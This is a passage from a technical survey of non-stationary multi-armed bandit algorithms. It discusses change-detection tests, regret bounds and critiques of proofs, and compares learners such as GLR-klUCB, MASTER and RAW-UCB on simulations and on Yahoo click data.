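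The error means that the published proof does not establish the first entry in the table above, but does not affect the algorithm or its measured regret. The proof also relies on the averaged delay bound for the CUSUM test, which an earlier section showed to be wrong.

A milder version of the same problem affects the modular theorem. The latency guarantee holds for a change that comes after a fixed number of samples. Huang and colleagues analyse the case where the test uses only forced plays, so the time of the last alarm determines this number. But their algorithm also gives the test the learner's own rewards, which makes the number of samples before the change depend on the rewards. A union bound over the at most T possible numbers multiplies $\delta_D$ by T. A larger γ can compensate for this, so the regret rate should not change. In 2026 Gerogiannis and colleagues stated their theorem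 for tests that use only forced plays, and described the version that uses all rewards as a practical variant.

### How low regret can go

Huang and colleagues also prove that for every learner there is a piecewise-stationary problem with at most N changes on which

$$R_T \ge \frac{\sigma}{27}\sqrt{(A-1)\,T\,(N+1)},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of normally distributed rewards. Garivier and Moulines had shown a bound of order $\sqrt T$, without N, and Seznec and colleagues (2020) one of order $\sqrt{ANT}$ for arms whose means only fall.

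The proof divides the horizon into N + 1 equal segments of L rounds. In each segment, either arm 1 has mean g and the others have mean 0, or one of the others instead has mean 2g. The proof chooses that arm to be the one the learner plays least in the first case, so the learner plays it at most L/(A − 1) times on average in that case. With $g=\sigma\sqrt{(A-1)/(4L)}$, that is too few plays to tell the two cases apart reliably. A learner that mostly plays arm 1 loses about g per round in the second case, and one that mostly plays other arms loses about g per round in the first. Each segment therefore adds regret of order gL, or $\sigma\sqrt{(A-1)L}$, and summing over the N + 1 segments gives the bound.

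For the size of the running example, with σ = 1/2, the gap g is 0.0056 and the lower bound is about 8. The changes in these hard problems are so small that even a CUSUM that knew both distributions would need some 40,000 samples to detect one, while the upper bounds assume that every change is detectable. The lower and upper bounds can still be compared if we add an arm that is always far worse than the others and whose mean jumps by 0.3 at every change-point. The tests can then detect every change. Playing the extra arm reveals only when the changes happen, and the lower bound already holds for a learner that knows these times, so the bound stays the same except that A − 2 replaces A − 1.

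A second lower bound covers problems in which every poor arm lies at least g below the best. If a learner's regret is at most $cT^p$ on all piecewise-stationary problems, for some p < 1, then on one of these problems it is at least

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2g}(N+1)(A-1)\Big[\log\frac{g}{8c}+(1-p)\log T-\log(N+1)\Big].$$

To rule out that a poor arm has become the best, the learner has to play it on the order of $\sigma^2\log T/g^2$ times in each segment, and each play adds g to the regret. When N grows slowly enough, the bound is of order AN log(T/N), which is far smaller than $\sqrt{ANT}$. On short horizons the bound can be vacuous. For example, a learner with regret 460 at 20,000 rounds has c of at least 3.2 for p = 1/2, which makes the bracket negative when g = 0.1 and N = 4.

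Huang and colleagues suspect that no learner can attain this bound but leave the question open. Their proof compares only problems with the same change-points, so the bound doesn't include the regret from detecting changes, and a learner that knew the change-points could match it by restarting at each one. The trade-off that Garivier and Moulines found between stationary and changing problems appears to confirm this suspicion when N is well below $\sqrt T/\log T$. A learner with regret of order N log T on a stationary problem must have regret of at least order T/(N log T) on some problem with two changes and equally large gaps, which for such N is far more than N log T.

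### The remaining factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$

The worst-case lower bound is of order $\sqrt{ANT}$, and the best upper bounds are of order $\sqrt{ANT\log T}$. The extra factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$ is about 3.1 at 20,000 rounds and 4.6 at a billion. The constants differ by much more. In the example, the lower bound is 8, GLR-klUCB's measured regret is 460, and the upper bound is in the thousands.

The logarithm in the upper bound has two sources. The first is the regret of UCB and klUCB within a segment. Replacing them with MOSS, which has a worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{AT}$ on stationary problems, removes this logarithm. The second is the test's latency of order log T, which contributes a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$ after forced plays are balanced against delay. Tolerating a number of false alarms proportional to N, as Liu and colleagues do, would reduce log T to log(T/N), which helps only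 if changes are frequent.

A learner that knew the change-points could restart MOSS at each one and achieve regret of order $\sqrt{ANT}$ without testing for changes. The gap between the bounds therefore leaves open whether not knowing the change-points must increase worst-case regret by a logarithmic factor. Proving that it must would require problems whose change-points the learner cannot predict, unlike the evenly spaced ones of Huang and colleagues.

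## Changes too small or too close together to detect

The regret bounds in the last section assume that the tests can detect every change before the next one occurs. The running example is far from meeting this condition, and so are most of the problems on which researchers have tried these learners. The learners often work anyway, for reasons the proofs do not explain. Other methods have guarantees without the condition, but they need a lot of computation or have thresholds too high to be practical.

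### How far apart the changes must be

After a restart, the test on an arm first has to learn the arm's mean, and after the next change it needs new samples to notice the difference. A segment therefore has to be long enough for the learner to detect the previous change and then fill the pre-change window for the next one. Huang and colleagues state the separation condition in exactly this form. Besson and colleagues define for change k the delay

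$$d_k = \frac{A}{\alpha_k}\left(\frac{4\,\beta}{\Delta_k^2}+1\right),$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the largest change in any arm's mean at that change-point and β is the threshold of the GLR test. The segment before change k must last at least twice as long as the larger of $d_k$ and $d_{k-1}$.

In the example, the rising exploration rate starts at 0.039, which forces a play of each arm every 78 rounds. The practical threshold is about 18, so the formula requires 4 × 18/0.3² = 800 samples of the changed arm, which take about 62,000 rounds to collect at that rate. Twice that is about 125,000 rounds, but the segments last only 4,000.

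A longer run makes the condition easier to meet. If the changes stay evenly spaced, the segments grow in proportion to T, while the required length grows only like $\sqrt{T\log T}$. For 4 evenly spaced changes of size Δ, Besson and colleagues reduce the condition to

$$\sqrt{T} \ \ge\ \frac{80\sqrt{A}}{\Delta^2}\sqrt{\ln T}+1 .$$

With 3 arms, Δ = 0.3 and the practical threshold, this requires about 42 million rounds, with segments of more than 8 million each. The proved threshold raises the total to about 200 million. If the changes have size 0.1, the formula gives 4.3 billion rounds even with the practical threshold. The longest runs of Besson and colleagues had 100,000 rounds, so none of their experiments tested the theorem where it applies.

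The condition also limits the number of changes to order $\sqrt{T/\log T}$. Huang and colleagues argue that this is the interesting range. If the number of changes grew in proportion to T, regret would too, even for a learner that needed only one sample to adjust to each change. They suggest that with a fixed number of changes, an ordinary learner's exploration might be enough. That is too optimistic in the worst case, since UCB fails on the adversarial problem in the first section, which has only one change.

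### Where the factor 1/Δ² comes from

The delay $d_k$ also enters the regret bound, because the proof counts a loss in every round until the alarm. Each delay contains $1/\Delta_k^2$, the number of samples needed to tell two means apart. Summing the delays gives the factor $1/\Delta^2$ in the bound for GLR-klUCB, where $\Delta$ is the size of the hardest change to detect.

The bound therefore tends to infinity as the smallest change shrinks to zero, but the regret does not. If no arm's mean changes by more than 0.01, the gap between the best arm and the one the learner is playing grows by at most 0.02. Missing such a change for a whole 4,000-round segment adds at most 80 to the regret.

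Besson and colleagues suspect that the factor is a limitation of their analysis, which requires the learner to detect every change. The separation condition comes from the same requirement, because the proof fails if the learner misses even one change, however little it matters. Suppose arm 3 in the example drops from 0.4 to 0.39 at round 10,000. Arm 3 was already the worst arm, so the learner doesn't need to react. But the smallest change is now 0.01 instead of 0.3, so the required spacing around it and the factor in the regret bound both increase 900-fold.

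Gerogiannis and colleagues still assume separated and detectable changes in their 2026 theorem for bandits with related actions, and they leave weakening that assumption to future work.

### When the condition fails

The condition fails in all the 100,000-round simulations in which Huang and colleagues compared the GLR and GSR tests. They ran twelve combinations of test and learner 2,000 times each, with random change-points at six different average spacings and changes of size 0.1 to 0.4. Even the widest average spacing, about 10,200 rounds, was far too small for the theorem, because at their exploration rate each arm got a forced play only about once every 4,200 rounds before the first alarm.

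The tests found between 2% and 6% of changes in runs with about 3,164 changes, and between 69% and 88% in runs with about 10. The table gives the number of consecutive changes a learner missed before its next detection, for each spacing.

| Average spacing, in rounds | Average changes per run | Missed in a row, Bernoulli GLR with klUCB | Missed in a row, all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,164 | 17.7 | 17.2 to 53.6 |
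| 100 | 1,000 | 5.9 | 5.1 to 11.3 |
| 316 | 316 | 3.3 | 2.8 to 4.6 |
| 1,004 | 100 | 2.4 | 2.1 to 2.9 |
| 3,177 | 32 | 2.1 | 2.0 to 2.3 |
| 10,197 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 to 2.1 |

In the densest setting, the means changed every 32 rounds, but the Bernoulli GLR test with klUCB raised an alarm only about once every 570 rounds, or about once per 18 changes. Huang and colleagues report no false alarms in this setting, but changes are so frequent that almost any alarm can be matched to a recent change. The detection rate there therefore measures how often the learner restarted rather than how well the test recognised particular changes.

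The values near 2 in the sparse settings are higher than independent misses would produce. UCB with the Bernoulli GLR test detected 88% of the changes at the widest spacing, so if it missed changes independently, the average run of misses would be about 1.1. Either misses cluster because change-points sometimes fall close together, or the count includes the change that triggered the alarm. In both cases, the learner recovers within a few changes.

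One reason for the recovery is that a GLR test can still detect a later change when its record includes rewards from before a missed one. Suppose an arm gives 200 rewards at mean 0.5 and 200 at mean 0.6, and the test misses this change. If the mean then jumps to 0.9, the test compares the new rewards with an old average of 0.55 and needs about 54 of them to raise an alarm. With a clean record of 400 rewards at 0.6, it would need about 72. A change that brings the mean back towards the average of the mixed record is harder to detect.

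Longer horizons help in practice as they do in theory. When changes came about 3,200 rounds apart, klUCB with the Bernoulli GLR test detected 70% of them. It detected 97% when Huang and colleagues extended the horizon to ten million rounds and the spacing to 79,000.

### Looking for changes of every size

AdSwitch, the learner of Auer, Gajane and Ortner, needs no separation condition. It plays a set of candidate arms in turn, discards an arm when its average shows that it is worse than another candidate, and restarts completely when it detects a change. It checks discarded arms with the random batches described earlier. A batch for detecting a change of size Δ lasts about $1/\Delta^2$ plays, where Δ is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

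In each round, the learner starts a check for a change of size Δ with probability proportional to Δ, so it does not need to assume a minimum change size. Before the first alarm, this probability is about $\Delta/\sqrt{AT}$ per round, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the example, a check for a change of 1/4 takes about 16 plays and begins about once in 980 rounds, while a check for a change of 1/8 takes about 64 plays and begins about once in 1,960 rounds. If a discarded arm becomes better than the best candidate by 1/4, the learner loses about 980 × 1/4 = 245 on average while it waits for the right check. If the arm becomes better by 1/8, the learner loses about 1,960 × 1/8, which is also 245. The expected loss from waiting is the same for every size of change, unless the next change comes before the check, in which case the loss is smaller.

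A test that relies on forced plays in rotation needs a number of rounds proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, and the learner loses $\Delta$ in each, so the loss grows like $1/\Delta$ as the change shrinks. The samples are also spread over a long stretch that may contain other changes. Besson and colleagues point out that AdSwitch's consecutive plays are particularly helpful in the analysis when the test misses some changes. A short batch usually falls within one segment, so its average estimates a single mean.

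AdSwitch limits the loss from these checks by skipping sizes far below an arm's gap, since an arm that trails by 0.4 cannot become the best through a change of 0.01. Each play in a check for changes of size Δ therefore loses at most a constant multiple of Δ. These checks take up a share of the rounds proportional to 1/Δ, so their average loss per round is of the same order for every size on the grid.

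The computation is a much bigger obstacle. In every round, AdSwitch compares an arm's average over its most recent plays with its average over an earlier interval, for every possible start of the recent stretch and every possible start and end of the earlier interval. This takes about 10¹⁷ operations in the example. Besson and colleagues ran a simplified version that tests only every 50 rounds and tries only every 20th value of each of the three positions. This cuts the work by a factor of 400,000, but the simplified version had higher regret than plain klUCB.

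### Counting only the changes that force a switch

A bound that grows with N still counts changes that no learner needs to notice. Suk and Kpotufe (2022), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, replace N with a smaller number. They call an arm's regret significant if, over some interval of n rounds, playing that arm throughout would have lost at least

$$\sqrt{A\,n}.$$

An arm becomes unsafe to keep playing once its regret over some interval since the last significant change reaches roughly the loss that a good learner could not avoid on a stationary problem of that length. A significant change occurs only when every arm has had such an interval, so that the learner must switch. Until then, the learner could safely have kept playing an arm that has not had one.

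An arm that trails the best by a constant gap $g$ reaches this level after $A/g^2$ rounds. In the example, arm 1 trails by 0.1 after arm 2's rise and becomes unsafe after 300 rounds. After the fall, arm 2 trails by 0.2 and becomes unsafe after 75 rounds. All four changes therefore count. Arm 3's drop from 0.4 to 0.39 doesn't count, because the safe arm remains safe. A rise of arm 2 that lasted only 200 rounds wouldn't count either, since playing arm 1 throughout would lose 20, which is less than $\sqrt{3\times200}\approx24.5$.

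Suk and Kpotufe's learner discards an arm when it detects a loss of this kind in the rewards, replays discarded arms over periods of random length, and restarts when it has discarded all of them. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is of order $\sqrt{ANT}$, where N is now the number of significant changes plus one. The learner does not need to know N, and constant changes in poor arms do not make a problem harder for it. This suggests that a problem's difficulty should not be measured by its smallest change.

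### MASTER

Wei and Luo's MASTER applies random checks to whole learners instead of single arms. It works with any stationary learner that meets certain conditions and has a bound ρ(t) on its average regret per round over t rounds, where ρ(t) is at least $1/\sqrt t$. MASTER divides time into blocks of $2^n$ rounds. For every m from 0 to n, it splits a block into intervals of $2^m$ rounds and starts a fresh copy of the learner in each with probability $\rho(2^n)/\rho(2^m)$. In each round, the copy with the shortest interval acts and the others pause.

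With ρ(t) = $1/\sqrt t$ and a block of 4,096 rounds, one copy runs for the whole block, and each interval of 256 rounds gets a fresh copy with probability 1/4, so there are 4 of these on average. A fresh copy explores all the arms again, so it can discover an improvement in an arm that the long-running copy has stopped playing.

Two tests decide when to restart. One compares the average reward of a copy that has just finished with the lowest estimate of the best mean since the block began. Rewards well above that estimate mean that some arm has improved. The other checks whether rewards since the start of the block have fallen short of the learners' estimates, which means that the arms have become worse. With δ as the error probability, the thresholds are $9\hat\rho$ and $3\hat\rho$, where

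$$\hat\rho(t) = 6\,(\log_2 T+1)\,\log(T/\delta)\,\rho(t).$$

Rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so neither difference can exceed 1. In the example, with the smallest ρ that the conditions permit and δ close to 1, the first threshold is always at least 58 and the second is always at least 19, so neither test can raise an alarm.

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, calculate the shortest horizon at which an alarm is possible. In general it is at least 1.24 billion rounds, and for a two-armed bandit with Wei and Luo's own ρ it is the 143 billion given in the last section. These figures are for the test with the higher threshold. The other test needs about 9 billion rounds in the two-armed case. Wei and Luo also require δ to shrink as a power of 1/T, which raises all of these numbers. Differences of realistic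 size would raise them further. If the difference could be at most 0.1, the general limit would be about 313 billion rounds.

Gerogiannis and colleagues also calculated MASTER's regret bound with its constants included. They found that for every horizon T up to 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds, the bound exceeds T, the largest possible regret. They conclude that, at practical horizons, MASTER behaves like a learner that restarts at random.

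Practitioners could lower MASTER's thresholds, as they do for the GLR test, whose practical threshold is about a third of the one with a proved guarantee. But MASTER's thresholds would have to fall by factors of 58 and 19 before an alarm became possible in the example, and by a factor of a hundred or more before either test could detect a difference of 0.2.

The second criticism concerns the proof. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026), which extends detection and restarting to reinforcement learning, disputes a lemma about how long MASTER takes to start a fresh copy of a given length once the current estimates have become too low. The lemma treats the coin flips that schedule the copies as independent trials with a fixed success probability, given that the current block is still running. But a block ends early when a test raises an alarm, and the alarms depend on which copies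 ran. Gerogiannis and colleagues argue that conditioning on the block still running therefore changes the probability and makes the flips dependent. They doubt there is an easy repair and believe the bound may need a completely different proof.

The objection may be weaker than they suggest. Whether a block is still running at round t depends only on the copies that started earlier, because a copy scheduled to start at round t has no effect before then. The flip for that copy should therefore keep its original probability, even given that the block is still running. A proof that reveals the flips one at a time might still work, although the lemma also conditions on an estimate that the new copy can influence. The 2026 paper on related actions, which treats the published proof as invalid, comes from the same group, so it is not an independent check.

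### When the arm being played reveals the change

A learner needs forced plays only because an arm it rarely plays may improve without being noticed. If this cannot happen, regret can grow like log T when the gaps and the number of changes are fixed.

Mukherjee and Maillard do so by assuming that all arms change together and by a significant amount. The learner then gets a new sample from the arm it is playing in every round, and a test on that arm's rewards is enough to restart all the arms. If arm 1 also moved by about 0.3 at every change-point of the example, the Bernoulli GLR test would raise an alarm after roughly 90 rounds, compared with about 4,100 rounds for arm 2's rise when the test relies on forced plays. The delay and the relearning after each change both last on the order of log T rounds, so their total grows like N log T. The assumption suits an outside event that affects every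 arm, such as a holiday that changes what all visitors click on, but it fails when a single article suddenly becomes popular.

Rewards that only fall give the learner a different kind of protection. A neglected arm can then become the best only because the arms above it have fallen, and the learner sees that happen in the rewards of the arm it is playing. Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020), in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, use this in a learner called RAW-UCB, which has no test, restarts or forced plays. For rewards between 0 and 1, its index for arm a is

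$$\min_{1\le h\le n_a}\left(\hat\mu_a^{h}+\sqrt{\frac{c\log t}{2h}}\right),$$

where $\hat\mu_a^h$ is the average of the arm's last h rewards and c is a constant. Because the mean never rises, the average of any stretch of recent rewards tends to overestimate the next one. Each window therefore gives a valid upper bound, and the learner uses the lowest. After a fall, the short windows that contain only new rewards take over.

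When arm 2 falls from 0.8 to 0.5 after round 8,000, ordinary UCB keeps playing it for about 1,500 rounds. With c = 1, which makes its bonus the same as UCB's, RAW-UCB leaves the arm after about 80 plays and loses 16 in reward, about the same as a learner that waits for the GLR test's alarm. With c = 4, the smallest value the proof allows, RAW-UCB takes about 250 plays to leave the arm.

Seznec and colleagues prove that RAW-UCB's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{ANT\log T}$ without any assumption about the spacing of the changes and without knowing N or T. By their count, the leading term in AdSwitch's guarantee is 56 times as large. Their lower bound from the last section shows that the worst-case rate is no better when rewards can only fall. But in that case a learner can achieve the worst-case rate and also logarithmic regret on problems with clear gaps, and no learner can achieve both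 when rewards may rise. Checking every window takes time proportional to t in round t, but a variant that keeps only windows of geometrically growing lengths reduces this to log t.

The protection disappears if an arm can improve. One of the windows RAW-UCB considers covers the arm's whole record, so with the same bonus, RAW-UCB's index is never higher than UCB's. In the example, RAW-UCB would return to arm 2 no sooner than UCB after the mean rises to 0.8.

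## Regret measured in simulations and on click data

The regret theorems assume much longer segments than most simulations provide, so the algorithms' performance on shorter problems has to be measured. The results depend heavily on how the researchers set the competing algorithms' parameters and on what prior information those algorithms received.

### Three arms and four changes

Besson and colleagues compared the learners on Problems 1 and 2, which they also used to compare global and local restarts. The largest change at each change-point is at least 0.3 on Problem 1, where one arm changes at a time, and at least 0.2 on Problem 2, where all three arms change at once. They supplied the number of changes N to every competing learner whose settings depend on it, and tried two sets of settings each for CUSUM and the two-window test (M-klUCB). The table shows regret, with the average number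 of restarts in parentheses. The oracle restarts klUCB exactly at the four changes.

| Learner | Problem 1, 20,000 rounds | Problem 1, 100,000 rounds | Problem 2, 20,000 rounds | Problem 2, 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 84 (4) | 114 (4) | 95 (4) | 127 (4) |
| klUCB | 998 | 4,769 | 541 | 2,425 |
| Sliding-window klUCB | 465 | 1,269 | 457 | 1,258 |
| Discounted klUCB | 581 | 1,731 | 591 | 1,787 |
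| Exp3.S | 870 | 2,125 | 662 | 1,587 |
| M-klUCB, w = 800 | 623 (1.8) | 1,811 (2.0) | 1,237 (0.6) | 7,726 (0.4) |
| CUSUM-klUCB, ε = 0.1 | 646 (5.0) | 1,776 (5.8) | 520 (8.6) | 1,249 (12.1) |
| CUSUM-klUCB, ε = 0.05 | 752 (11.1) | 2,018 (28.5) | 534 (15.1) | 1,270 (38.5) |
| GLR-klUCB, global restart | 460 (2.1) | 1,420 (2.8) | 443 (4.0) | 989 (4.0) |

Sliding-window klUCB was the strongest competitor to GLR-klUCB. On Problem 1 it had lower regret than every version of GLR-klUCB at 5,000 rounds (186 against 199) and at 100,000 (1,269 against 1,403 for local restart, the best version). On Problem 2 it had lower regret at 5,000 rounds (182 against 206) and at 10,000 (288 against 298). GLR-klUCB had lower regret in the other four cases, but clearly so only on Problem 2 at 100,000 rounds. In the other three, the difference was 3% or less.

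On Problem 2, the learner can observe every change because it always affects the arm being played. GLR-klUCB restarted exactly four times, with almost the same regret in every run (a spread of 20 around 989). On Problem 1, an arm the learner rarely plays can improve without the learner observing it. GLR-klUCB restarted 2.8 times on average there, and its regret had a spread of 340 around 1,420. The sliding-window method continually relearns all the arms, so its regret was nearly the same on both problems.

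CUSUM raised too many alarms. With the smaller allowance it restarted 38.5 times on Problem 2, although restarting every arm at every change would have taken only 12 local restarts. The threshold h = ln(T/N) is too low for such a small allowance. With this threshold, the bound on false alarms from the section on CUSUM, $2T/e^{rh}$, grows like $T^{1-r}$, and r is about 0.4 for an arm with mean 0.5. Five times as many rounds should therefore produce about 2.6 times as many false alarms, and the restarts rose by factors of 2.6 and 2.5 on the two problems. Even so, CUSUM-klUCB had about half the regret of klUCB on Problem 2.

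M-klUCB had the opposite problem and restarted too rarely. With a window of 200, it never restarted on Problem 2 at any horizon. With a window of 800, it averaged 1.0 restarts at 5,000 rounds but only 0.4 at 100,000, even though the segments were twenty times longer, because the threshold rises with T. To trigger a restart, the averages of the window's two halves must differ by 0.22 at the shorter horizon and 0.25 at the longer one, and the changes can be as small as 0.2. M-klUCB ended with three times the regret of klUCB, which has no change test. Forced plays probably made the missed changes worse because they add to the rewards recorded for a neglected arm. If the arm later improves and the test misses it, these old rewards hold its average down.

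The sliding window performed worse on irregular problems. On the thousands of random 5-arm problems from the section on forced plays, its regret was 826, against 515 for plain klUCB and 611 for GLR-klUCB at the full exploration rate. Its window formula counts every change, including those that leave the best arm in place. With 6 changes in 20,000 rounds, the window is about 360 rounds long, and the learner has to keep exploring all five arms within it. GLR-klUCB's regret of 252 at a tenth of the exploration rate can't be fairly compared with the sliding window's 826, because Besson and colleagues varied the rate of forced plays but always set the window length by the formula.

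### Five arms and up to 3,164 changes

Huang and colleagues also report regret for the 5-arm, 100,000-round simulations in which they varied how often the arms change. The table gives the means over 2,000 runs.

| Learner | 3,164 changes | 1,000 changes | 100 changes | 10 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 17,044 | 15,089 | 12,635 | 7,563 |
| klUCB | 19,556 | 17,784 | 14,626 | 8,541 |
| MASTER | 16,481 | 15,466 | 14,121 | 13,289 |
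| CUSUM-klUCB | 23,309 | 19,029 | 10,120 | 4,455 |
| M-klUCB | 23,635 | 18,187 | 7,890 | 3,513 |
| GLR-klUCB, Bernoulli | 13,334 | 9,490 | 3,682 | 976 |
| Bernoulli GLR with klUCB | 13,247 | 9,429 | 3,671 | 972 |
| Bernoulli GLR with UCB | 13,317 | 11,276 | 6,166 | 2,030 |

The last two rows are detection-augmented procedures. With about 10 changes, the best of them had less than a third of M-klUCB's regret and about a ninth of klUCB's. MASTER had higher regret than plain UCB in every setting except the one with the most changes, which fits the earlier finding that its tests cannot raise an alarm at this horizon.

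The choice of stationary learner mattered more than the choice of test. With about 10 changes, replacing klUCB with UCB doubled the regret, whereas replacing the Bernoulli GLR test with any of the other three tests added at most 31%. With 3,164 changes, UCB had lower regret than klUCB, and UCB with the Gaussian GLR test had the lowest regret, 12,808. Huang and colleagues explain that UCB plays poor arms more often than klUCB does, which helps when the arms keep changing. For the same reason, UCB without a test beat klUCB without a test in every setting.

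CUSUM-klUCB and M-klUCB did worse than plain klUCB when there were 1,000 changes or more, even though, unlike klUCB, they were given information about the changes in advance. The reason is probably their exploration rates, which grow with the number of changes, N. Besson and colleagues set the rate for both learners to $\sqrt{NA\log T/T}$, which is 0.76 at 1,000 changes and more than 1 at 3,164, so every round is a forced play at 3,164 changes. Both learners lost about 0.23 per round there, and their results varied little from run to run, as one would expect from random choices.

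The same formula gives about 7,400 forced plays when there are 10 changes. At a regret of 0.23 each, these would account for about half of M-klUCB's regret. Huang and colleagues set the rivals' parameters as the original papers recommend, but tuned their own exploration constant. Part of their lead therefore comes from fewer forced plays rather than a better test. They also left out the sliding-window and discounted learners, so the table omits the strongest rival from Besson and colleagues' experiments.

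### Linear and other structured bandits

In their 2026 paper on bandits with related actions, Gerogiannis and colleagues tested detection-augmented procedures on nine kinds of bandit, including linear bandits, generalized linear bandits with an S-shaped curve, graph bandits, and problems with smooth reward functions, contexts or combinations of items. They paired the GLR and GSR tests with a stationary learner suited to each problem, such as LinUCB, the version of UCB for linear rewards. They compared these procedures with MASTER and, depending on the problem, sliding-window, discounted and scheduled-restart methods. Each run lasted 50,000 rounds with about 660, 76 or 9 changes on average, and they averaged results over 15 runs. The detection-augmented procedures had the lowest regret overall. Their advantage was largest when segments were long and smaller when changes were frequent.

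Two features of these problems make changes easy to detect. In the linear problems, each change redraws the whole parameter vector, so the mean of every action moves and the learner can detect the change from the action it is already playing. The procedures therefore needed almost no forced plays. The noise is also small in most of the problems, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A jump of 0.3 then gives 4.5 units of log-likelihood per reward, compared with 0.19 for the coin flips of the running example. After 1,000 old rewards, a Gaussian GLR test set for that noise level would need about four new ones instead of 87.

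Meng and Wu's ICASSP paper, *Change Detection Methods for Non-Stationary Stochastic Linear Bandits*, describes a learner that runs LinUCB without forced plays. It tests each action separately for changes and restarts completely after any alarm. One version uses a two-sided CUSUM, and the other compares the average of an action's last W rewards with the average of its first W. Meng and Wu argue that a change in the shared parameter shifts the rewards of all actions, so it can be detected from the few actions LinUCB favors.

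This is not true of every change. If the parameter moves from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the action (1, 0) keeps its mean of 1, while the mean of the action (0.7, 0.7) rises from 0.7 to 1.4. A learner that plays only the first action cannot detect this change. Meng and Wu's analysis excludes this case by assuming that the mean of every action changes by a minimum amount. Their main simulation also excludes it, because the parameter and the 50 actions lie on a circle of radius 1. The best action then has a mean close to 1, which falls whenever the parameter moves to another point on the circle.

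In that simulation, the parameter takes four positions a quarter-turn apart during the first 25,000 rounds, then returns to the first and stays there for another 25,000. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the rewards. Over 100 runs, both versions had much lower regret than sliding-window, discounted and scheduled-restart LinUCB. Meng and Wu computed the settings for those three algorithms from the true total movement of the parameter, but chose the windows and thresholds for their own two versions directly. The window version's alarm threshold was 0.8 here and 0.5 for gradual changes.

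The CUSUM settings look odd because the allowance of 1 is about as large as the drop in the best action's mean. The sum therefore has no drift after a change and reaches its threshold of 10 only through random fluctuation, which takes roughly 120 rewards. The window version needs about 40 rewards to detect a change. Both delays are short compared with the segments. The CUSUM and window versions also had the lowest regret for noise levels from 0.1 to 2 and for 2 to 30 dimensions.

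### Gradual drift

Detection works better under gradual drift than one would expect from the piecewise-stationary model. When Meng and Wu turned the parameter slowly through a full circle, their learners performed about as well as methods designed for drift. Gerogiannis and colleagues moved the reward function steadily from one random setting to another over 50,000 rounds, and their procedures also performed well.

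They also let the parameter take a random step of length at most δ in every round. Here they compared the detection-augmented procedure with WeightUCB, a discounted method that was given the true amount of variation in each run. At the smallest steps, WeightUCB had 7.3 times the regret of the detection-augmented procedure on one problem with S-shaped rewards and 3.4 times on another. With linear rewards, WeightUCB had lower regret only when δ exceeded about 0.1. In that problem the parameter has five dimensions and a length of at most 1, so steps of that size can move it a distance of 1 in about 140 rounds. Gerogiannis and colleagues suggest that a slowly drifting problem looks stationary over the rewards a learner has seen recently, and that the test restarts the learner once the total shift is large enough to matter. They have no regret bound for this case.

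### Yahoo's click log

Liu and colleagues turned Yahoo's log of front-page clicks into simulated arms. They averaged each article's clicks over successive blocks of 5,000 time steps of about a second each, and drew simulated clicks at those rates. Averaging creates abrupt changes even when an article's click-through rate falls smoothly, because the simulated rate is constant within each block and jumps between blocks. In their other main problem, the switching problem, each arm's mean jumps at random times to a new value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

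The curve $a t^b + c$ was fitted to each learner's regret up to round $t$. If $b = 1$, regret grows linearly with $t$. Rexp3 is a learner for adversarial rewards that restarts on a fixed schedule, and PHT-UCB is the version of CUSUM-UCB that uses the Page-Hinkley test.

| Learner | Switching problem | Yahoo, 5 articles | Yahoo, 100 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM-UCB | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| PHT-UCB | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
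| Exp3.S | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Exp3.R | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Sliding-window UCB | 0.84 | 1 | 1 |
| Discounted UCB | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
| Rexp3 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |

The ranking of CUSUM-UCB and PHT-UCB reverses between the switching problem and the Yahoo data, which is consistent with the earlier comparison of their tests. With 100 articles, CUSUM-UCB's lead over Exp3.R shrank to 0.03.

These exponents describe how regret grows within a single run, so they do not test the theoretical rate of about $\sqrt T$. That rate describes how final regret grows across runs with different horizons, with a fixed number of changes and settings chosen for each horizon. In the switching problem, changes arrive at a constant rate, so every learner's regret eventually grows in proportion to time, and an exponent of 0.7 partly reflects how early the run stopped. The exponent alone also does not determine the level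 of the regret, which depends on a and c as well.

The exponents of 1 for the sliding window probably come from its settings. With segments of about 15,000 rounds, the recommended window is roughly 900 rounds, so each of the 5 articles appears about 180 times per window. The UCB bonus is then about 0.14, much larger than the differences in click-through rate of about 0.01, so the learner shows the articles almost at random.

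Change detection may not explain the low exponent of CUSUM-UCB. With Liu and colleagues' threshold of 200, the test needs about 13,000 showings of one article to detect a fall of 0.02 in its click rate, so it probably detected few changes. A fair check would compare CUSUM-UCB with a UCB that has the same forced plays and no test, but every UCB learner among the seven has a forgetting mechanism. Liu and colleagues set ε and M from what they knew about the data, tuned the threshold and the exploration rate by simulation, and also gave the competing algorithms N and T.

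Besson and colleagues summarise another experiment on Yahoo's log, run by Seznec and colleagues. It has nine problems, each covering the 12 hours from 6 p.m. on one day in May 2009. Click-through rates mostly fall during those hours, and Seznec and colleagues estimated them with a moving average over 30,000 samples, which does not create artificial steps. GLR-klUCB with local restart and no forced plays had the lowest regret on all nine problems. RAW-UCB, which was built for falling rewards, did almost as well without needing to know T. Since neglected articles rarely improved, these problems hardly test whether a learner can find an arm whose reward has risen.

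### Other recorded data

Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) also used nine sets of recorded data. *DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, describes how they built these sets.

| Data | Actions | Rounds | Where the rewards come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor settings for fetching data early | 11 | 26,224 | measured processing speed |
| Stock prices (two sets) | 50 in one set | 2,000 in that set | closing prices plus added noise |
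| COVID-19 trials | 13 | about 74,000 | recorded patient outcomes, by month |
| Yahoo clicks, simulated | 64 | 50,000 | smoothed click-through rates, multiplied by 10 |
| Yahoo clicks, replayed | 51 | 50,000 | recorded clicks |
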